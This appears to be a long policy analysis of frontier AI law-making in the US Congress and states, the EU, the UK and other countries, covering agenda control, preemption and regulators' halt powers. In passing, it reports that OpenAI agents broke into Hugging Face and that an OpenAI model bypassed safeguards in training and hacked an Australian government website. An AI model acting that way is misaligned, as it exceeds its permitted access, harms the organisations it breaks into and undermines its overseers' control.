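In practice, the majority party controls the subpoena power. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a subcommittee, told OpenAI that he was investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat in the minority, could only request information from OpenAI by letter. Democrats will take over the committee chairs in January, and Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas would follow. The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation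 Caucus, which House members started in November, cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor.

Disclosure can still give lawmakers information they can use. In November the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Before Huang testified at one private and one public hearing in early December, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. The prospect of questioning may have influenced the company, but no committee could have imposed that requirement, and Nvidia can drop it unless a law or regulation prevents it.

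Some critics think the form of these inquiries affects whether laws follow. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed forums at which technology executives and others briefed senators. The forums produced a road map that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, but bills on political deepfakes and high-risk AI stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them. They may be right, but the antitrust bill of 2022 never got a vote on the Senate floor, even though it had sponsors in both parties and had won a public committee vote.

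## Law-making in the European Union, the United Kingdom and other parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary system, the government usually controls most of parliament's time as well as its votes, so it can block a bill on frontier AI without a vote by leaving it out of its legislative programme. Such bills seldom fail in committee, because those that ministers dislike seldom get that far.

In Britain, the standing orders of the House of Commons give government business priority at every sitting, except on a limited number of days for the opposition and backbenchers. Bills from individual MPs, known as private members' bills, get 13 Fridays in a session. Opponents can block such a bill by talking until time runs out, because at least 100 MPs must vote to end the debate and many MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. A bill that would cost public money, such as one creating an AI regulator,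 also needs a spending resolution, which only a minister can propose.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill in 2026 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called it arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK so far, but said it was unlikely to make much progress without government support. The Commons had listed the bill's first full debate for 13 November.

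When ministers want a law, the same procedure can take a single day. On Saturday 12 April 2025, both Houses passed an act that let the government keep British Steel's blast furnaces running. A government with a secure majority could probably pass a frontier AI law in weeks, so the obstacle is getting ministers to propose one.

### How the EU institutions agree

Control of the agenda also matters in the European Union, although it has no government with a majority behind it. The European Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. For a proposal to become law, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, must both adopt the same text. The Commission can withdraw a proposal while they are still negotiating, as it did in 2025 with a directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The Council generally needs unanimity to amend a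 proposal against the Commission's wishes.

Parliament and the Council each settle on a position, then their negotiators meet privately with the Commission in talks known as trilogues. If they reach a deal, Parliament adopts the agreed text and the Council approves it. If they don't, the bill goes to a second reading, where a majority of all members of Parliament can reject the Council's version and end the process.

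In the Council, most laws need a qualified majority, which is at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any 13 states can form a blocking minority, which is a group large enough to stop a law. A smaller group needs at least four members and more than 35 per cent of the population, so three large countries cannot block a law by themselves. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

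| States opposed | Number | Approximate share of EU population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy | 3 | 47% | No, fewer than four states |
| France, Germany, Italy and Malta | 4 | 47% | Yes |
| The 13 least populous states | 13 | 10% | Yes, only 14 states remain |

### The dispute over foundation models

The first row became important in November 2023. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and based its rules on how people use AI. The Act would ban a few uses and impose duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. By October negotiators were moving towards a tiered system with the strictest rules for the most powerful models.

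France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for these models, and a negotiating session on 10 November broke down. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a "model card" describing each model, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. They also had companies to protect, namely Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were trying to catch up with American developers and had lobbied against strict duties.

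The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. Every provider of a general-purpose model (the term that replaced "foundation model") must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, with some exemptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The deal kept the code of conduct as a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet the binding duties.

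The three governments had therefore failed to prevent binding rules, though they probably made them lighter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Act does not require outside evaluation of models. It also finds that the EU's rules cover more models and a wider range of harms than any US state law.

They had reasons to settle. They needed a fourth state to form a blocking minority, and rejecting the rules on models would have meant rejecting the entire Act, including exemptions for police and national security that several governments wanted. Elections to the European Parliament were due in June 2024, and a failed deal might have left the subject to a new Parliament. France held out longest, but on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text. No blocking minority ever voted against the Act, but the possibility of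 a veto was enough to change what the negotiators offered, as the possibility of a referendum was in Immergut's account of Swiss health insurance.

### The 2026 Omnibus

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties began in stages. Those on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and most of those on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Once the Act was in force, the default favoured regulation, because the remaining duties would begin on schedule unless the Commission, Parliament and Council agreed to change the law.

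The EU institutions did agree to postpone the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, when many of the technical standards needed for compliance were unfinished. The proposal was part of a package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity. This was one of ten "omnibus" packages that followed a call from EU leaders to simplify legislation, according to a Council statement (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institutions split off the AI part and fast-tracked it to meet the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

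| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in areas such as employment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
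| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Council committed by letter on 13 May, before Parliament's final vote on 16 June, to accept Parliament's position. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June at a meeting of employment and health ministers (Council of the EU, 2026), which was possible because any group of ministers can take such a formal decision. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

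Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and links the new ban on intimate images to a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Parliament counts only votes for and against, and the text would have passed by 423 to 231 even if every abstainer had voted no. But the abstentions suggest that many members were unhappy with it. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, describes growing divisions, especially among French members. The right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise, and most French liberals and Socialists also withheld their support.

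The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and postponing part of it took eight months. Delaying a law's start gives opponents a second chance to weaken it, when companies face compliance costs and the public has yet to see any benefit. The approaching deadline also helped those who wanted the postponement. Defenders of the original dates could have blocked it, but businesses would then have had to meet duties without the standards that explain how. The data protection proposals in the same package had no such deadline, and Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them when the AI part took effect.

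The change was limited, though. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause in regulation. The Omnibus left the duties on frontier developers in place and strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Office's power to fine these developers began on schedule in August. Supporters of regulation also got new bans in return for the delay.

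### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, Britain's Labour government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The speech lists the bills that ministers plan for the coming session of Parliament. According to an opinion article, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024 and a consultation was expected in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, announced 37 bills (LabourList's *King's Speech* (2026)), but none was a dedicated AI bill (Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026)). The closest was a bill to let companies test new technologies, including AI, under controlled conditions.

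Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. This raised the standing of AI policy but did not lead to a bill. In September Narayan wrote to a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan 2026). In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the accompanying plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

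One explanation for the delay is disagreement within the government. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Another is Britain's dependence on foreign models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that regulation already delays British access to these models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. This is weak evidence against a frontier AI law, since Britain had delays without one, but ministers may worry that new rules would make the delays worse.

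Two parliamentary committees have called for legislation. On 14 September 2026, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which urged ministers to introduce an AI bill, create a new regulator and ban the most dangerous uses. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people whom AI systems harm. It also objected that large developers could pass liability on to the less powerful organisations using their systems. The government had two months to respond but no duty to agree.

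The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) dealt with frontier models more directly in November. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt a model. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session to give a regulator the power to pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. Seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to Labour, the governing party. Unlike committees of the US Congress, however, British select committees cannot advance or block bills.

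The government chose a smaller measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services and was already before Parliament. In May, Sobel had proposed an amendment giving ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, and data centre operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch and on 19 October put forward its own clause in the House of Lords, leaving details to later regulations and a consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

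Accounts of that clause differ. Smith describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, says the clause lets the government gather information when an AI agent causes an incident after people lose oversight or control of the agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. On either account, the clause is closer to oversight than to an emergency halt order. Some peers wanted to go further and proposed giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers and creating a single cyber regulator, but the government opposed a single regulator (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*).

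Control of the agenda can help a government regulate as well as avoid regulating. Smith complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Parliament one day to examine it. MPs debated the bill again in late November, so there was more scrutiny than she expected. But Onwurah's exchange suggests they still had little idea how ministers would use the clause.

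In the week of 30 November, Burnham warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill. His plans, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, included international standards and another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but no frontier AI bill.

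### What the House of Lords can win by delay

No party has a majority in the House of Lords, so a British government can lose votes there even when it controls the Commons. The Parliament Acts let the Commons override the Lords after about a year, but only on bills that started in the Commons. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered data sharing and digital identity checks, started in the Lords, so peers could have blocked it outright. Ministers would then have had to start again with a new bill.

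In 2025 the House of Lords tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government had been consulting on whether to let developers train on such works unless the owners opted out. On 12 May the Lords voted 272 to 125 for a disclosure amendment from Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party. Two days later the Commons removed it by 297 to 168, on the ground that enforcement would cost public money, over which the Commons has the final say.

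By convention, the Lords do not insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected for that reason, so Kidron proposed different wording. This also prevented the bill from falling, which happens if both Houses insist on incompatible positions and neither offers an alternative. The Lords defeated the government several more times, including by 242 to 116 on 2 June. The Commons reversed each defeat, and the Lords gave way on 11 June.

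They won some concessions. The resulting act required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects within nine months, instead of the twelve ministers had first offered, with a progress statement after six. The dispute also brought musicians and authors a month of publicity. But the amendments had been meant to impose a duty of disclosure on developers, and the act included no such duty.

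Peers had a strong formal veto but settled for reports and deadlines, because most of them did not want to lose the rest of the bill and members of an unelected chamber generally accept that the Commons should prevail. They could still delay the government. Delay is more effective near the end of a session, when a delayed bill may lapse, and is impossible when the government has no bill that peers can amend. The Lords could attach copyright rules to a data bill, but they could not make ministers introduce a bill on frontier AI.

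Peers have tried the same method since. In March 2026 they voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or that nobody has assessed for that risk. They also passed a government amendment that would let ministers change online safety law through regulations, which both Houses would have to approve (de Wolfe, in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*). Kidron objected that the government amendment created powers without promising any protection. Such an amendment lets ministers respond to pressure from the Lords while still deciding whether and when new duties begin.

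### Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia

Unlike Britain's government, Canada's introduced an AI bill, but it never became law. Justin Trudeau's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have set requirements for "high-impact" AI systems but left much of the detail to later regulations, an approach that critics in both industry and civil society disliked. Trudeau led a minority government, so opposition parties could outvote his members on the committee studying the bill, and the committee's work dragged on through 2024. On 6 January 2025 he announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. The Commons could have revived the bill in the next session, but an election was called before it could do so.

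A government that controls the agenda can therefore stop a law much more easily than it can pass one. A prime minister without a majority needs support from other parties, and because the bill combined AI with privacy reform, a dispute over either could delay both. The government itself also chose to prorogue Parliament, so opponents of the AI bill did not have to defeat it. Trudeau's reasons for leaving had little to do with AI.

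Japan's government had no majority in the lower house either, but it got the AI Promotion Act through the Diet within a few months, in May 2025. The act asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful cases and issue guidance, but sets no fines. South Korea's National Assembly passed a stronger law in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president. Of the 264 members who took part, 260 voted in favour. The law imposes safety duties on developers of very large models but caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

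South Korea has a presidential system, so its case is better evidence about the effect of light duties than about parliamentary government. Both countries' laws fit the idea that actors who disagree can most easily accept small changes to existing policy. They also fit a simpler explanation, that their drafters wanted to promote AI and never sought strict rules. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow credits the two countries' AI councils of officials, technical experts and industry representatives with allowing rapid decisions within democratic limits. Including industry may speed up agreement partly by keeping out proposals that industry would fight.

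Australia's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI can question the company but has no veto over its decisions. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). An inquiry can establish what happened and embarrass a company that refuses to explain itself. But OpenAI is American, and Australian investigators would struggle to compel its executives to testify or to obtain documents in California. On 13 October, British MPs questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind after hearing from former employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). That session, like a congressional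 hearing, also could not make the companies change a model.

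## State laws and federal attempts to override them

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier AI developers, while Congress enacted none.

These laws have effects far outside the states that passed them. A state can regulate companies that do business with its residents, even when most of the burden falls elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. California has about 12 per cent of the American population, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, so a frontier developer can't realistically avoid it. A developer also trains a model once and sells it across the country, so following the stricter rules everywhere would usually cost less than running a separate safety programme for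 California.

Companies can more easily limit a rule's effects to one state if the rule applies when someone uses a product. They can check users' ages only in that state, or withdraw a chatbot from it. Rules on training and testing are much harder to confine to one state, so a single large state can in effect set them for the whole country.

The dispute over preemption is largely about who can block regulation. Without preemption, any of the fifty states can pass its own law with only the approval of its legislature and governor. Once Congress has displaced state law, anyone who wants a stricter rule has to get it through Congress, where either chamber can stop it by doing nothing.

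### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a federal law requires frontier developers to undergo one outside audit a year, and a state requires two. If the federal law is a floor, the state's rule still applies and developers need two audits. If it is a ceiling, the state can't enforce the second one. Congress could also forbid state rules without writing any of its own, which is usually called a moratorium. The table shows how many audits a year a developer would need in each case if only one state's rules applied to it.

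| State's own rule | No federal law | Federal floor of one audit | Federal ceiling of one audit | Moratorium, no federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One audit a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two audits a year | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A federal ceiling can make the law stricter for most of the country, because most states require no audits, but states cannot go beyond it.

### The veto of SB 1047

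California's legislature passed the first major frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly outside audits from 2026 and the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer that broke the law, but no agency would have approved models in advance. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

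Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after both chambers had passed it. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model put to a dangerous use could be as great a threat. The veto ended the bill. An override required two-thirds of each chamber, but the Assembly had passed the bill with fewer votes than that, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

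Newsom then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. CSIS found that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained a shutdown requirement.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, obtained similar concessions without a veto. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million and brought the text close to SB 53.

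### Three laws on one template

The three state laws use the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
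| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours; file ownership details with the state | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; in force January 2027 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from January 2028 | $3 million for repeat violations |

In California and Illinois, developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, also reserves AI regulation to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so Chicago cannot adopt its own stricter rules.

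None of these laws lets an official stop a model, although a proposal made in California in November 2026 would add an emergency power. The nearest equivalent is SB 53's requirement that a large developer comply with the framework it publishes. A company that promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk breaks the law if it does so. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a training run costing $100 million.

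Audit requirements have been harder to enact than disclosure requirements. CSIS reports that legislators removed outside evaluation from California's SB 53 and, after fierce opposition, from New York's RAISE Act before the texts were final. Illinois did adopt an outside evaluation requirement. Two other Californian bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that met safety standards, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state from 2027 and follow independence rules before carrying out audits required by state law. Neither bill set a computing threshold or gave anyone the power to stop a model, and neither had become law by the end of 2025.

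### The 99–1 vote and the defence bill

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium they put in the budget reconciliation bill covered laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill in May. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that Congress should not prevent states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections, such as a children's online safety bill. She and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, negotiated a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

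Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Once the compromise had failed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep the provision, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Still, the moratorium had divided Republicans. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, led a group of Republican governors against it.

Party leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* reports that on 25 November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing a federal ban on such laws. In early December the leaders left preemption out of the bill because it had again attracted more opposition than they were willing to risk in legislation they needed to pass.

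### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would become ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. The order also called for a national standard that would override conflicting state laws, but only Congress could enact one.

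The order did not cancel any state law. Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It can bind anyone else only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power, and no statute lets him set aside state AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made the same argument days after the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

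Each part of the order therefore depends on the courts or Congress. The task force can challenge a state law in court, but only a judge can strike it down. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only on subjects Congress has authorized them to regulate. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt such a law. A policy statement also only describes how an agency interprets the law. Congress can constitutionally attach conditions to grants such as the broadband money, but the Supreme Court requires it to state them clearly. A president therefore has a weak legal case for adding a new condition to an existing programme.

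An executive order that does not bind the states can still influence them, because a state may need federal money or may not want to spend years defending a law in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a less strict law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

The White House has also used political pressure. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill, HB 286, with duties similar to those in SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died. The White House had no formal power to block it, but had influence over the people who did. That influence has limits, since in June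 Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), states would keep their laws of general application, their rules on their own use of AI, and their zoning powers, including over where AI infrastructure goes. The framework would thus have removed state rules on the models themselves, but developers would still have needed local consent for data centres.

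### From a ceiling to a floor

The draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have imposed much of the three states' template nationally, with outside audits every six months. In return, its three-year preemption clause would have stopped states from making, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the federal audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the preemption clause, unless Congress renewed them.

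The line between development and use is not always clear. If a state required chatbots to be safe for children, for example, a company might have to retrain its model to comply. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to look at a law's practical effect rather than its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on pork sales because they in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By that test, the draft would have displaced more than the three frontier laws. His examples included Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

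Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He was most concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as models became more capable and their risks harder to deny. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states also opposed the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

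The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the summary lists existing laws as the clause's targets, naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would have kept their laws protecting minors and their rules for companies that use AI, and their attorneys general could have chosen to help enforce the federal duties.

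Trahan's post-election rewrite, which she summarised on 19 November, turned the ceiling into a floor that would leave state laws that are more protective in force. The same day, two Democrats and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. One of the Democrats, Sara Jacobs, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy's support shows that a floor can appeal to Republicans who want to protect their own states' powers. A floor offers much less to developers, who would have to follow federal rules as well as any stricter state ones.

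A federal floor would also leave courts or regulators to decide which laws are "more protective", which is hard to judge for most differences less simple than the number of audits per year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applies its main duties to developers with over $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, whereas the states use a revenue threshold of $500 million. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would fall under the main federal duties but not the heaviest state ones. A company with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in spending would fall under the heaviest state duties but not the main federal ones. Neither approach is stricter for every company, so Congress would need to specify whether to compare laws as a whole, duty by duty or company by company.

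### Uniform rules or state authority

The most common argument for a national standard is that complying with many different state laws is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

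This argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier models. The association's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the strictest rule. He also worried about small businesses, but the heaviest duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Lawyers disagree about how much these laws vary. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine saw a common state model. A developer can at least meet all three states' reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at risk.

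National security is a better reason for federal rules. Cyberattacks and biological weapons can cross state borders, and federal agencies have expertise and classified information that states lack. Bullock is particularly doubtful about audits under SB 315. Developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, and the act gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. He also thinks xAI has complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. Another objection is that state laws can be undemocratic, since people in the other 49 states have no vote on a Californian law that in practice governs the models they use.

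Supporters of state authority reply that the alternative to state law has so far been no law. They also value the states as places to experiment, and the federal bills seem to have drawn on state legislation. Bullock found that parts of the June draft's transparency rules copied SB 53 almost word for word, and the draft included outside audits soon after Illinois's legislature had voted for them. The experiments have covered a narrow range, though, and no state has yet tested a power to stop a model. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to what companies already did became law.

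Many defenders of state power are also more concerned with other uses of AI. Fiefia wants states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. States might therefore resist a ceiling limited to catastrophic risk less than they resisted the broader attempts. Bullock would accept such a ceiling if strong federal rules replaced the state laws it removed.

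Congress can displace state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but a federal audit system needs testing methods and qualified auditors that don't yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that preemption could come first, leaving a period with no working rules at either level. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement has begun.

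## Regulators' powers to approve, correct or halt a model

A law can give a regulator four main powers over a frontier model. A disclosure duty requires the developer to give the regulator or the public information, such as how it manages risks or what went wrong in an incident. A corrective order requires the developer to fix a fault the regulator has found. Pre-release approval forbids release until a public authority consents. An emergency halt order stops training, use or release immediately.

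These powers put the burden of acting on different people, so inaction has different results.

| Power | Who has to act | If the regulator does nothing | Stages it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The developer, by publishing or reporting | The model stays in use | Any stage the law names, including internal use |
| Corrective order | The regulator, which has to find a fault and give evidence of it | The model stays in use | After release |
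| Pre-release approval | The developer, which has to satisfy the regulator | The model stays unreleased | Release |
| Emergency halt order | The regulator, quickly and often on incomplete evidence | The model stays in use | Any stage the law names, including training |

If a regulator can test ten models a year and developers finish fifteen, five models have to wait if release requires approval, but go on sale untested if the regulator has only corrective powers. The five also go on sale untested under an approval system if the law treats a model as approved when the regulator hasn't responded within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

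### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to require disclosure and corrective action for general-purpose models, but not to approve them before release. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office.

The Office usually begins by requesting documents or information. If the response is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of outside experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

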